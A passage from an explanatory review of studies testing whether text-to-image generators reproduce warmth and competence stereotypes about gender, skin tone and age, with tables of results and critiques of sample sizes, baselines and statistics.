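To reduce the problem, Balestri's software evened out the contrast and used the brightest parts of the background to estimate the colour of the light. It then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, grouped the remaining pixels by colour, and matched the most common colours to the nearest tone on each scale. The correction probably works less well when the background is black, because there is little to calibrate against, and it can't remove the effect of make-up.

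Skin tone also can't be used to test predictions about Asian or Hispanic people, because their skin ranges from light to dark. Race labels are reliable only for some groups. When Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to identify the race of faces, the raters were right 89 to 97 percent of the time for white, Black and Asian faces, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. The classification software made similar errors, so the researchers merged those three groups into "Others". The predictions about Hispanic people may therefore be impossible to test from faces alone.

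Human annotators, unlike simple colour measurements, can allow for shadows and make-up, but they are slow and bring their own expectations. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, the three annotators agreed least about skin colour. They were the researchers themselves and knew what the theory predicted. Annotators may also be able to guess from a scowl which word was in the prompt.

Software can label thousands of images without being influenced by the hypothesis. Its errors matter most when they vary with the trait word, for instance if it mislabels angry women as men. Wei and colleagues checked for this by requesting faces of a stated gender, race and age with each emotion. Their software, FairFace, identified at least 97 percent of each gender correctly under every emotion and rarely confused white with Asian faces. It was less accurate for age, but was usually off by only one age group.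 Any study that uses software to compare "friendly" with "threatening" faces needs a similar check.

### Ambiguous words, missing pictures and small samples

A trait word can change who appears in the images for reasons unrelated to character. "Cold" could produce freezing people, and "competitive" often produced athletes in the study by Fraser and colleagues. If a generator tends to show athletes as young and Black, "competitive" will produce more young Black people whether or not the generator links them with ambition. Using several words with similar meanings reduces this risk. For example, Wei and colleagues got similar mixes of people from "sad" and "unhappy".

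Some prompts produce no usable picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says the company's software refuses some requests and blocks some finished images. In a test of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of OpenAI's two new models, with prompts written to produce forbidden violent images, the software blocked 16 percent of them. "A threatening person" is a much milder prompt, but it seems likelier to be blocked than "a friendly person". If the software blocked men with guns more often than scowling women, the remaining pictures would overstate how often the system shows threatening people as women. The card reports no test of which people the system draws by default, so outside researchers have to measure that baseline.

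Researchers discard images too, as Wei and colleagues did when they replaced every image in which their software found no face. They replaced the most images for "fearful", because several generators drew people covering their faces with their hands. An audit should therefore report how many images were discarded for each word, as well as who appeared in the rest.

Some systems have a language model expand a short prompt before passing it to the image generator. If the language model turns "a friendly person" into "a smiling young woman in a café", it has added a gender that the user didn't specify. The test then still shows what users of the product will see, but not what the image generator learned from its training pictures.

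Sample size also matters. Fraser and colleagues generated 12 images per trait word and 24 for the baseline. If 6 of 12 people are women, the true share could plausibly be from 25 to 75 percent. With 400 images the margin is about 5 points either way, and with 1,000 it is about 3. They partly made up for their small samples by pooling the six words at each end of agency and communion, for 72 images per group. Pooling makes the average more reliable, but one unusual word can still strongly affect it.

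### What counts as success

A prediction succeeds if the group's share moves from the baseline in the expected direction, for several words with similar meanings and in several generators. The size of the change matters less, because the survey ratings predict it poorly. The ratio of white to Black people is the measure for testing the firm prediction that "friendly" favours white people over Black people.

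If a group's baseline share is already close to zero or 100 percent, a lack of further change isn't evidence for or against the prediction. A study that compares opposite words without a baseline can provide evidence about direction, but it can't show which word changed the mix of groups. If "friendly" and "threatening" both raise a group's share, at least one of the predictions for that group has failed, even if the group appears more often for the word the theory favours. A change that appears for only one word or in only one generator is weak evidence about warmth or competence in general.

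## Did prompts taken from stereotype theory produce the expected faces?

In October 2022, Fraser and colleagues ran the first direct test, on DALL-E 2, Midjourney v3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. For communion, the ABC model's counterpart of warmth, two of the three generators matched the prediction about gender, but none matched the predictions about skin tone or age. Newer generators have replaced all three systems, so the findings are now partly of historical interest.

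### The words and the prompts

The prompts used 32 words, taken from both ends of 16 pairs of opposites in the ABC model. The table lists the words in matching order, so "powerless" is paired with "powerful". For beliefs, calling the progressive end "high" is only a convention.

| Dimension | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | powerless, low-status, dominated, poor, meek, passive | powerful, high-status, dominating, wealthy, confident, competitive |
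| Beliefs | religious, conventional, conservative, traditional | science-oriented, alternative, liberal, modern |
| Communion | untrustworthy, dishonest, unfriendly, threatening, unpleasant, egoistic | trustworthy, sincere, friendly, benevolent, likable, altruistic |

Five of these words were substitutes. "Friendly", "unfriendly" and "unpleasant" replaced "warm", "cold" and "repellent", which were too ambiguous to give reliable pictures. "Meek" and "passive" replaced "unconfident" and "unassertive", which occur less than once per million words in a large collection of American film and television subtitles.

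The substitute words are not exact equivalents. "Meek" suggests gentleness as well as a lack of confidence, so it may bring some communion into the agency list. Including "friendly" makes this a slightly worse test of the ABC model, because Koch dropped the word from the communion scale, but a better test of the stereotype content model, whose warmth scale includes it.

The basic prompt was "portrait of a friendly person", and the other words replaced "friendly" in turn. DALL-E 2 usually produced a colour photograph, and the researchers reran the prompt when it did not. The other two generators tended to produce artistic or abstract pictures, so the researchers added "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a colour film. People who name a film in a caption are probably not posting typical photographs, so the phrase could itself affect who appears. This matters little when comparing two words within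 one generator, but it makes it harder to tell whether a difference between DALL-E 2 and the others comes from the systems or the prompts.

With 12 pictures per word and 24 for the baseline, "portrait of a person", each generator produced 408 pictures, which makes 1,224 altogether.

### From pictures to numbers

The three researchers labelled every picture themselves, quickly and from first impressions. For gender, they could choose male, female or neutral. For age, "younger" meant under 30, "older" meant over 60, and a middle category covered the ages between. Skin could be lighter, darker or medium, and the instructions gave a Scandinavian, an African and a Filipino person as examples. The analysis left out pictures that gave no clue to a feature.

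The researchers turned the labels into numbers and averaged them. Darker skin counted as +1, medium as 0 and lighter as −1, so a face that two annotators called darker and one called medium scored 0.67. An average near zero for a whole set of pictures can therefore result from either a mixture of light and dark skin or medium skin throughout.

Cohen's kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

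| Generator | Gender | Skin tone | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Agreement was lowest for Stable Diffusion, whose pictures were the least realistic. Such random disagreement tends to hide real differences, so finding no effect of skin tone or age in Stable Diffusion is weaker evidence than finding no effect of gender in DALL-E 2.

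All three annotators were women in their thirties and forties with lighter to medium skin and degrees from Western universities, although they grew up in different parts of the world. They might share habits of judgement that kappa can't detect, for example about what a 30-year-old looks like.

### Predictions and results

Fraser and colleagues expected both high-agency and high-communion words to produce older people and lighter skin, with more men for high-agency words and more women for high-communion words. They expected progressive words to produce younger people and lighter skin, but made no prediction about gender because the surveys showed no clear difference.

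Midjourney and Stable Diffusion mostly drew women for the baseline prompt "a person", while DALL-E 2 mostly drew men. All three favoured lighter skin, DALL-E 2 less than the others, and strongly favoured young people.

In the main test, the researchers compared the pooled pictures at the two ends of each dimension, with 72 at each end for agency and communion and 48 at each end for beliefs. They used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another, and counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time.

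| Prediction | Midjourney | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High communion: more women | As predicted | No significant difference | As predicted |
| High communion: lighter skin | No significant difference | Opposite | Opposite |
| High communion: older people | Opposite | Opposite | No significant difference |
| High agency: more men | As predicted | No significant difference | No significant difference |
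| High agency: lighter skin | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| High agency: older people | As predicted | Opposite | No significant difference |
| Progressive beliefs: gender (no prediction) | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Progressive beliefs: lighter skin | As predicted | No significant difference | As predicted |
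| Progressive beliefs: younger people | No significant difference | As predicted | As predicted |

For communion, two results agree with the predictions, four contradict them and three show no significant difference. For agency, two agree, one contradicts and six show no significant difference. The predictions about beliefs did best, with four results that agree, none that contradict and two that show no significant difference. Fraser and colleagues write that many of the significant differences confirmed their hypotheses, which is fair for the study as a whole, since eight results agree and five contradict. But half of those eight concern beliefs, a dimension that the stereotype content model does not have. On the two dimensions that resemble warmth and competence, four results agree with the predictions and five contradict them.

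The gender results in Midjourney are the best evidence for the theory. High-agency words produced more men and high-communion words produced more women, so power and kindness went with different genders, as the idea of mixed stereotypes implies. Most of the words in both groups are complimentary, so a generator that only sorted people into good and bad should have produced a similar mix of men and women for each.

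In DALL-E 2, words from the high end of every dimension produced younger people. This was true of power (agency), progressive beliefs and kindness (communion), so the age results look more like a single scale. Stable Diffusion showed the same tendency, but only the difference for beliefs was significant. The surveys predict the reverse for both agency and communion. A general link between youth and attractive words would explain these results more simply than a link between youth and warmth.

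The skin-tone prediction for communion was doubtful from the start, so finding no difference would have been weak evidence against the survey ratings. A difference in the opposite direction is harder to reconcile with those ratings, because they place white people above Black people on communion.

### Which words made the difference

The pooled averages conceal large differences between words. The table gives the clearest patterns that Fraser and colleagues describe.

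| Word | Who appeared |
|---|---|
| "friendly" | More women in Midjourney |
| "likable" | Younger people in all three; more women in Midjourney; lighter-skinned women in Stable Diffusion |
| "unpleasant" | Older people in all three; more men in Midjourney; lighter skin in DALL-E 2 |
| "threatening" | Lighter skin in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion |
| "dishonest" | More men in Midjourney; lighter skin in Stable Diffusion |
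| "untrustworthy" | Lighter skin in DALL-E 2 |
| "high-status", "dominating" | More men in Midjourney |
| "powerless" | More women in Midjourney |
| "powerful" | Lighter-skinned women in Stable Diffusion |
| "competitive" | Slightly more darker-skinned men in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion |
| "poor" | Darker-skinned men in all three |

"Threatening" helped to cause the reversed skin-tone result in two generators. In one of them, Stable Diffusion, the opposite words may matter as much as any association between threat and white people. Its result came from "threatening" and "dishonest", whose opposites are "benevolent" and "sincere". The average skin score for those two opposites was close to zero, although the generator otherwise strongly favoured lighter skin. So at least part of the gap arose because people shown as kind or honest had darker or more varied skin than usual. The 24 baseline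 pictures are too few to tell reliably whether "threatening" also made people lighter than the baseline.

The skin-tone result was the opposite of what was predicted. The annotators knew the hypotheses and the threatening portraits were dimly lit, and both of these likely sources of error would have pushed the result toward the prediction. The reversal is therefore more believable than a confirmation of the same size would have been.

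For gender, Fraser and colleagues single out "dishonest" and "unpleasant" as the low-communion words that had an effect in Midjourney. They report no comparable effect for "threatening", although more men was one of the safest predictions for that word. "Friendly" did produce more women, which is the study's most direct success in predicting the effects of "threatening" and "friendly".

"Likable" and "unpleasant" had the most consistent effect on age. They are also the words in the communion list that could most easily describe someone's looks. A person may be called "likable" just for having a nice face, which wouldn't be enough to call them "altruistic". If "likable" acted as a synonym for "attractive" in the prompts, its link with youth would be poor evidence about warmth.

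Some words in the other lists probably influenced who appeared by suggesting a costume or setting, as "competitive" did with athletes. "Traditional" produced darker-skinned women in all three generators, dressed in the traditional clothing of various cultures. "Traditional" and "religious" account for much of the skin-tone result for beliefs in Midjourney, where "modern" and "science-oriented" mostly produced lighter-skinned people. Fraser and colleagues found it striking how rarely darker-skinned women appeared overall, and "traditional" was the main exception.

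### The word "poor"

The clearest result shared by all three generators was that "poor", a word about status, produced darker-skinned men. In Midjourney, it was the only word with a strong tendency to do so. In DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, it also came closest of any word to producing both the oldest and the darkest-skinned people.

Low-agency words were supposed to produce darker skin, women and younger people. "Poor" fits only the prediction about skin, because it produced men in every generator and relatively old people in two of them. The surveys by Fiske and colleagues do not predict the darker skin, because their respondents stereotyped poor Black people and poor white people in much the same way.

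The effect of "poor" on skin tone also disappeared in the pooled results, where agency made no significant difference to skin tone in any generator. A null result for a whole dimension can hide a very strong association with one of its words. Suppose, for example, that each word produces 12 people, half light-skinned and half dark-skinned, except for one low-agency word whose 12 people are all dark-skinned. The low end would then have 42 dark-skinned people out of 72 and the high end 36 out of 72. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

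Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, returned to the subject with DALL-E 2 and newer versions of the other two systems, Midjourney v5 and Stable Diffusion XL. "A low-income person" tended to produce darker skin and "a wealthy person" lighter skin, so the association between poverty and darker skin did not depend on the word "poor" or on the 2022 versions. The follow-up is not strong independent evidence, because the same three people labelled the pictures, 12 per prompt, and had deliberately chosen prompts that gave consistently biased results in at least one of the generators. It shows that the association persisted, but is weak evidence of how typical it is of words about status.

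The annotators agreed much more on skin tone this time, with scores between 0.82 and 0.93 on a measure similar to kappa. More realistic pictures may have helped, but so may the choice of prompts with extreme results.

### How much the results can bear

Fraser and colleagues tested three dimensions on three features in three generators, which makes 27 comparisons. With a 5 percent threshold, one or two would be significant by chance if the words had no effect. They found 13, far too many to attribute to chance alone, though any one of the 13 could still be an accident. A common precaution is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it here to about 0.2 percent. The paper marks which differences pass the 5 percent threshold but doesn't give exact probabilities, so a reader can't tell which would pass the stricter one.

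The words had effects, but only 8 of the 13 significant differences went in the direction the theory predicted. Guessing each direction by coin toss would do at least that well 29 percent of the time. This comparison is generous to the study in one respect, because it treats the 13 results as separate experiments. Generators trained on similar pictures are likely to repeat each other's successes and failures, so their results contain less information than separate experiments would.

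The number of words is a more serious limit than the number of pictures. The 72 pictures come from only six words, and pictures made with the same word resemble one another. In the earlier example, if two of the six low-end words gave only dark-skinned people, the low end would have 48 dark-skinned people out of 72, against 36 at the high end, and the difference would pass the 5 percent test. Two unusual words would produce a "communion effect" to which the other four contributed nothing. Fraser and colleagues describe something close to this in Stable Diffusion, where the skin-tone result came specifically from "dishonest" and "threatening". In DALL-E 2, it came from three words.

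Single words have the opposite problem, since 12 pictures can reveal only very large effects. If a generator drew 9 women out of 12 for "friendly" and 3 for "unfriendly", the difference would just pass the usual significance test, but 8 against 4 would fall well short. The patterns in the table of words are therefore best treated as leads for larger studies, except where two or three generators agree.

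Even the pooled comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect. With 72 pictures at each end, a study has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the share of women only if the change is about 23 percentage points or more. Survey respondents rate women somewhat warmer than men, and a generator that reproduced this difference might change the share of women by less than that. So the null result for gender and communion in DALL-E 2 does not show that the association was absent.

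The baseline is also imprecise. With 12 of 24 pictures showing women, the true share of women could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 69 percent. Still, the baseline shows that Stable Diffusion mostly drew women for "a person" but drew more men than women across the trait words in general, which a comparison of opposites would have missed. This happened on all three dimensions, so it looks like an effect of adding almost any adjective. Low-communion words increased the share of men further, and only that further increase is evidence about communion.

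Every prompt also followed the same template. Balestri found that the mix of men and women from two later generators changed when "someone" replaced "a person" in the prompt, so "someone threatening" might have produced different faces in 2022 than "portrait of a threatening person". Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary because the sample was small and the prompts lacked variety.

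They suggest that the differences from human stereotypes may arise because captions omit traits that people take for granted, because developers tune generators to make attractive art, and because some developers try to make the output more diverse.

Later studies with larger samples or newer systems have found some of the same surprising results. Wei and colleagues found that words for negative emotions shifted the output of eight newer generators towards white, middle-aged men. Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Draw an Ugly Person*, found that "dishonest" and "unpleasant" mostly produced white men, often middle-aged, while the opposites of such words mostly produced young adults. Neither study set out to test the stereotype content model, but Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, started from it and used the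 two words that Fraser and colleagues had left out, "warm" and "competent".

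## Do warmth words produce women and competence words men?

When Weinmann and colleagues tested three generators in 2025, the word "competent" greatly increased the share of men, but "warm" did not increase the share of women. The survey ratings, by contrast, firmly predict more women for warmth and only weakly predict more men for competence.

### The 2025 experiment

Weinmann and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and methods. They expected a plain "person" prompt to produce more men than women, adding "warm" to produce more women, and adding "competent" to produce even more men.

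Every prompt began with "color portrait photograph of a", followed by "person", "warm person" or "competent person". The researchers gave the prompts to DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing), Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL in early March 2025, and repeated the process four weeks later in case the first results were a temporary fluctuation. This produced 64 pictures per prompt from each generator, or 576 in all, whereas Fraser and colleagues had 12 per trait word.

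Weinmann labelled each picture as showing a woman or a man. Messingschlager independently labelled a fifth of them and agreed every time. The table gives the number of women.

| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 31 of 64 (48.4%) | 54 of 64 (84.4%) | 56 of 64 (87.5%) | 141 of 192 (73.4%) |
| "warm person" | 29 of 64 (45.3%) | 56 of 64 (87.5%) | 52 of 64 (81.3%) | 137 of 192 (71.4%) |
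| "competent person" | 18 of 64 (28.1%) | 27 of 64 (42.2%) | 0 of 64 (0%) | 45 of 192 (23.4%) |

A large majority of the images for "person" showed women, which contradicted the first hypothesis. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of efforts by companies such as OpenAI to reduce bias. That doesn't fit their data very well, since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 was the only one of the three generators without a significant surplus of women. They also suggest that generators may associate colourful portraits with women. Every prompt asked for a colour portrait, so this can't explain the differences between the words, but it may have made women so common already that "warm" could not raise their share much.

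### The odds ratios

The odds of a man appearing were 51 to 141 (0.36) for "person" and 147 to 45 (3.27) for "competent person". That is an odds ratio of 9.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5.7 to 14.3. Weinmann and colleagues describe this as a man being 9.03 times more likely to appear, which confuses odds with probability. The share of men rose from 26.6 to 76.6 percent, so men appeared 2.9 times as often.

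The same calculation for each generator gives these odds ratios for men, compared with "person":

| Word added | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "competent" | 2.4 | 7.4 | Undefined | 9.03 |
| "warm" | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.11 |

The odds ratio for "competent" in Stable Diffusion XL is undefined because all 64 people it showed were men, but it must be very large. Even if 5 percent of the people it generates for that word were women, the odds ratio would be 133, and a run of 64 men would happen less than 4 percent of the time. Stable Diffusion XL therefore contributes heavily to the combined odds ratio, which is 3.6 for the other two generators alone.

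Weinmann and colleagues also tested whether each mix differed from an even split, which ranks the generators differently. They report an overrepresentation of men for "competent person" in DALL-E 3 but not in Midjourney, where the share of women, 42.2 percent, is not significantly different from half. However, "competent" has a stronger link with men in Midjourney. Midjourney started from 84.4 percent women, and the word changed its odds about three times as much as it changed DALL-E 3's.

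The baseline matters even more for "warm". Women make up 71 percent of the warm people and men make up 77 percent of the competent ones, so if we compare the two trait words directly and ignore "person", the generators seem to follow both stereotypes (odds ratio 8.1). *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, a blog post by bidt, the Bavarian research institute that funded the study, makes this comparison. It describes the two ratios as almost the reverse of each other and uses them as an example of men appearing as competent and women as warm, but doesn't mention the pictures for "person".

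Those pictures show that the whole shift came from "competent". The odds ratio of 8.1 between the two trait words is the 9.03 for "competent" divided by the 1.11 for "warm". If "warm" had favoured women, its ratio would have been below 1. Most of the warm people were women because most of the people were women even without that word.

### How strong is the evidence against a link between women and warmth?

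The result for "warm" rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The odds ratio, inverted to give the odds of a woman, is 0.90, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.58 to 1.41. A ratio of 1.2 is well within that interval and would fit the modest gap in the survey ratings.

Two of the generators also could show only a small increase, because more than 84 percent of the people they depicted were already women. DALL-E 3 could have shown a larger one, but its count of women fell from 31 to 29. With 64 pictures per prompt, however, even a true increase from 48 to 60 percent could easily have gone undetected.

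Weinmann and colleagues acknowledge that "warm" may have produced pictures of people who felt physically warm, for instance because they were wearing a woolly hat. Fraser and colleagues had replaced the word with "friendly" to avoid such ambiguity. If many of the pictures showed physical warmth, "warm person" was close to a neutral prompt and should have produced roughly the same mix as "person". Weinmann and colleagues recommend repeating the test with words such as "friendly" and "trustworthy".

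The experiment didn't include any cold or hostile words either, so it didn't test whether women appear more often for warm words than for cold ones, or who looks threatening.

"Incompetent" was also missing. The result for "warm" makes it unlikely that every adjective would have produced men, but adjectives at both ends of the competence dimension might have. Men would then represent the whole dimension, not just its high end.

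### Sixty-three trait words in DALL-E 2

An earlier study, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023), used many more words. It prompted DALL-E 2 with 63 personality traits that psychologists had compiled for research on agency and communion. The researchers collected 50 pictures of people per trait. Three paid annotators judged each picture, and the majority decided its label. The researchers had also planned to test Stable Diffusion, but for some traits more than half of its pictures contained no people.

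For "person", DALL-E 2 drew 70 percent men. Naik and Nushi list the traits that produced only men and those that produced at least as many women as men:

| Who appeared | Traits |
|---|---|
| Only men | intelligent, rational, decisive, strong-minded, energetic, industrious, striving, reliable, moral, self-critical, dogmatic, boastful, egoistic, gullible |
| At least as many women as men | affectionate, harmonious, sensitive, supportive, warm |

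Here "warm" did raise the share of women, from 30 percent to at least 50 percent, an odds ratio of at least 2.3. One word with 50 pictures would be weak evidence, but "affectionate", "sensitive" and "supportive" have similar meanings and had a similar effect. Since "affectionate" and "supportive" can hardly refer to temperature, their effect also makes the woolly-hat explanation of the 2025 result more plausible.

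The link with women doesn't hold for every trait that counts as warmth in the stereotype content model. The model's warmth scale includes "trustworthy" and "sincere", yet "moral" and "reliable" produced no women. Men were in the majority for "friendly", "trustworthy", "honest" and "caring", which were also on the list of 63, although women may still have exceeded their 30 percent baseline.

The results for "intelligent" and "rational" agree with the theory on competence. If women made up 30 percent of the people generated, 50 pictures without a woman would be practically impossible. But "gullible", which suggests a lack of competence, also produced only men. This is just one word, and a gullible person may be trusting rather than stupid, but the result is a reason to test "incompetent" before concluding that generators link men with high competence in particular.

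The same pattern appears in image search. Ulloa and colleagues (2024), cited by Weinmann and colleagues, found that adding "intelligent" to a search made women even more underrepresented in the results. A generator trained on pictures from the web could have learned the association from them.

### Competent people and people at work

"Competent" may produce images of men partly because it suggests someone at work. People often use the word to describe professionals, and many generators mostly show men in most occupations. If "a competent person" produces something like a business portrait, the person's gender will depend partly on whom the generator usually shows in business portraits.

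Some results for occupations fit this explanation. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4 percent showed men. Stable Diffusion XL, which drew no women when asked for competent people in the other study, was skewed somewhat more towards men than the older version 1.5 or the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. *BAFIS* (2026), which also tested occupations, found an equal mix of women and men in DALL-E 3 but a strong bias towards men in Midjourney 6.1. Weinmann and colleagues tested the same two versions and found that "competent" had a much larger effect in Midjourney. So Midjourney draws mostly women when asked for a person, but far more men when the prompt mentions a job or competence.

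This is only a rough match across three generators, and it doesn't show that the people in the "competent" pictures were dressed for work. Researchers could check by labelling clothes and settings as well as gender. They could also prompt the generators with words such as "clever", which describe ability without suggesting employment.

In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) used Midjourney in 2023 to create portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics professions. The portraits showed almost exclusively men. According to Weinmann and colleagues, the two researchers also added trait words to prompts for scientists, and competence words produced men more often than warmth words did.

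That result may support only one half of the stereotype, though it seems to support both. If nearly all of the scientists were already men when the prompt had no trait word, competence words could hardly have added more. Most of the difference would then have to come from warmth words adding women, the reverse of what happened in 2025. A comparison of warmth words with competence words alone can't show which of them caused the difference.

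### Adjectives in nine languages

Trait words are a small part of the research on gender in generated images. In Wu and colleagues' table of evaluations, eleven entries use professions and four use adjectives. One of the four is MAGBIG, a benchmark from *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024). It has prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages. The researchers generated 100 faces per prompt with each of five generators and used FairFace to label their gender.

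The adjectives include "gentle", "considerate", "honest", "decisive", "intellectual" and "unreasonable", but not "warm", "competent", "friendly" or "threatening". Friedrich and colleagues report results for adjectives separately and find that gender is less skewed for them than for occupations. They measure skew as the average distance between each word's share of women and 50 percent, in either direction, so an adjective that produces 90 percent women and one that produces 90 percent men both score 40 points.

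A generator that drew gentle men and decisive women would therefore get the same score as one that followed the stereotypes exactly. The researchers also counted how many occupations had a majority of women, but they give no such count for adjectives. Friedrich and colleagues had language models sort the adjectives by stereotype, and the models classed ten as male and ten as female. An auditor could easily check whether a generator follows these stereotypes by comparing the share of women in the two groups.

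The example pictures suggest which gender each word tends to produce. Two generators, MultiFusion and AltDiffusion, drew stereotypically female images for "emotional person" in five languages. The pictures for "ambitious" are less consistent. AltDiffusion drew six women for the German prompt and six men for the Japanese one. Six pictures per prompt are too few to establish a difference, especially as the researchers chose them as a striking illustration.

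Grammar may also have affected the German pictures. The German word *Person* is feminine even when it refers to a man, so its articles and adjectives are feminine too. Any bias from this would not be evidence of whether Germans associate ambition with women. But across the whole benchmark, the amount of bias had no clear relationship with how much a language uses grammatical gender.

### How the generators drew women and men

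A generator can also reproduce a stereotype by making women look warmer than men, regardless of how many of each it shows. To test this, Weinmann and colleagues generated another 768 portraits, half of "a man" and half of "a woman", and compared their smiles, head tilt and face size in the frame.

The researchers had planned to record whether each person smiled, but this barely varied within each generator's portraits. Everyone smiled in DALL-E 3's portraits and 97.3 percent did in Stable Diffusion XL's, while only two of Midjourney's 256 portraits showed a smiling person. The researchers therefore measured how strongly the smiling people smiled, using the angle between the corners and the middle of the mouth.

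| Feature | Women (average) | Men (average) | Generators with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of the lips, among people who smiled | 16.6° | 14.0° | DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 7.7° | 5.6° | DALL-E 3 and, slightly, Stable Diffusion XL |
| Face as a share of the picture | 10% | 13% | DALL-E 3 and Midjourney |

Viewers tend to see smiling faces as less dominant, and psychologists associate a tilted head with low dominance. A larger face can make a person seem more competent. All three differences therefore fit the traditional stereotype, with women looking friendlier and men more commanding. DALL-E 3 showed all three even though its mix of women and men for "person" was almost even, so an audit that only counted women and men would have missed them.

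The differences could arise because generators copy the conventions of portraits, rather than from beliefs about warmth. Women smiled more intensely than men in a century of American school yearbooks, and painters have tilted women's heads more than men's since the 14th century.

Smiling may also help explain why "warm" had so little effect. Under Bayes' rule, the word favours women only if it fits a larger share of the generator's women than of its men. If a person only has to smile to fit "warm", nearly everyone qualifies in DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL and nearly no one does in Midjourney, so the word would do little to distinguish women from men. This is speculative, because the smiles were measured in portraits of "a man" and "a woman", and a stronger smile might fit the word better.

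The gap in smiling is much wider in some other pictures. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a study of people in work settings, found that 74.5 percent of the women drawn by the generator Ideogram were smiling, compared with 33.3 percent of the men. If "warm" only selected smiling people from those pictures, it would multiply the odds of getting a woman by 2.2. In the same study, DALL-E 3 mostly gave both genders neutral expressions, although women were more likely to smile widely. The request for a portrait photograph therefore probably helps explain why everyone DALL-E 3 drew in the other study was smiling.

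### Generators released in 2026

No published test appears to measure how trait words such as "warm" and "competent" change the mix of women and men in images from a generator released in 2026. The closest recent work mostly studies occupations or prompts with no trait word. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tests newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, on 1,831 neutral prompts. It rates how stereotyped the pictures are on a scale from 0 to 5, and both systems average above 3, but these scores don't show whether adding a competence word produces more men.

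The 2025 odds ratios can't be assumed to hold for newer systems, but they show why a test should measure how much a word changes the odds in each system. Balestri found that 99 percent of the people Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced for "a person" were women, compared with 36 percent for GPT Image 1.5. If "competent" had the same effect in both as it had in Midjourney, the share of women would fall to 93 percent in Gemini and 7 percent in GPT. An auditor who looked only at the images of competent people would conclude that one system favours women and the other favours men, and would miss that the word had reduced the odds of a woman by the same factor in both.

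## Do hostile descriptors produce darker-skinned people?

Several versions of Stable Diffusion have drawn mostly people of colour when the prompt names a kind of person, such as "a thug" or "a terrorist". When it names a hostile trait, such as "cruel" or "dishonest", generators have more often drawn white men. Both kinds of prompt describe someone low in warmth, so warmth alone would not predict this difference.

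### "Thug", "terrorist" and "poor person"

The best-known evidence on role labels comes from *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri et al., 2022). The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each prompt, which consisted of "A photo of the face of" and a description that mentioned no race or nationality. "A thug", "a person stealing" and "a poor person" produced faces with dark skin and stereotypically Black features. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. "An illegal person" also produced brown faces, which the researchers compare to the American image of the "illegal" Latin American immigrant. "An attractive person" produced faces close to a white ideal, with features such as pale skin and blue eyes.

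For these descriptions, Bianchi and colleagues describe what they saw and show ten randomly chosen pictures from each hundred, but give no counts. They say they chose this approach because vivid examples can alert people to a harm in a way that percentages may not. Without counts, though, readers can't tell whether "thug" produced 70 Black faces or 100, or how much any description changed the mix of faces from what "a person" would have produced.

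They did count faces for occupations, where American labour statistics allow a comparison with real people. They classified each picture by using CLIP to check whether it was closest to an average of photographs of white, Black or Asian people. By this measure, 99 percent of the software developers in the pictures were white, compared with 56 percent in the United States. American cooks are more likely than American chefs to be white, but Stable Diffusion produced mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs, which matches the prestige of the jobs rather than the people who do them.

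No demographic statistics exist for "thugs", so nobody can measure how much the generator exaggerates. A comparison for "poor person" would depend on whether the baseline is American or global, because white people are the largest group among poor Americans but a small minority of the world's poor.

Bianchi and colleagues also tried to override the associations. The prompt "a white poor person" still produced mostly people with darker skin, with added features such as blue eyes, and many of the people shown for "a white terrorist" had long beards. Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt for a terrorist made little difference. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a policy brief by the same researchers, concluded that the model could not separate poverty from Blackness or terrorism from Middle Eastern identity.

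Some of the link between terrorism and ethnicity could come from a link between terrorism and beards. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion gave nearly all Middle Eastern men a beard, brown skin and traditional clothes. An annotator who has the same stereotype may label a face Middle Eastern because it has a beard. But beards can't account for the brown skin that Bianchi and colleagues describe.

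### The same labels in three versions of Stable Diffusion

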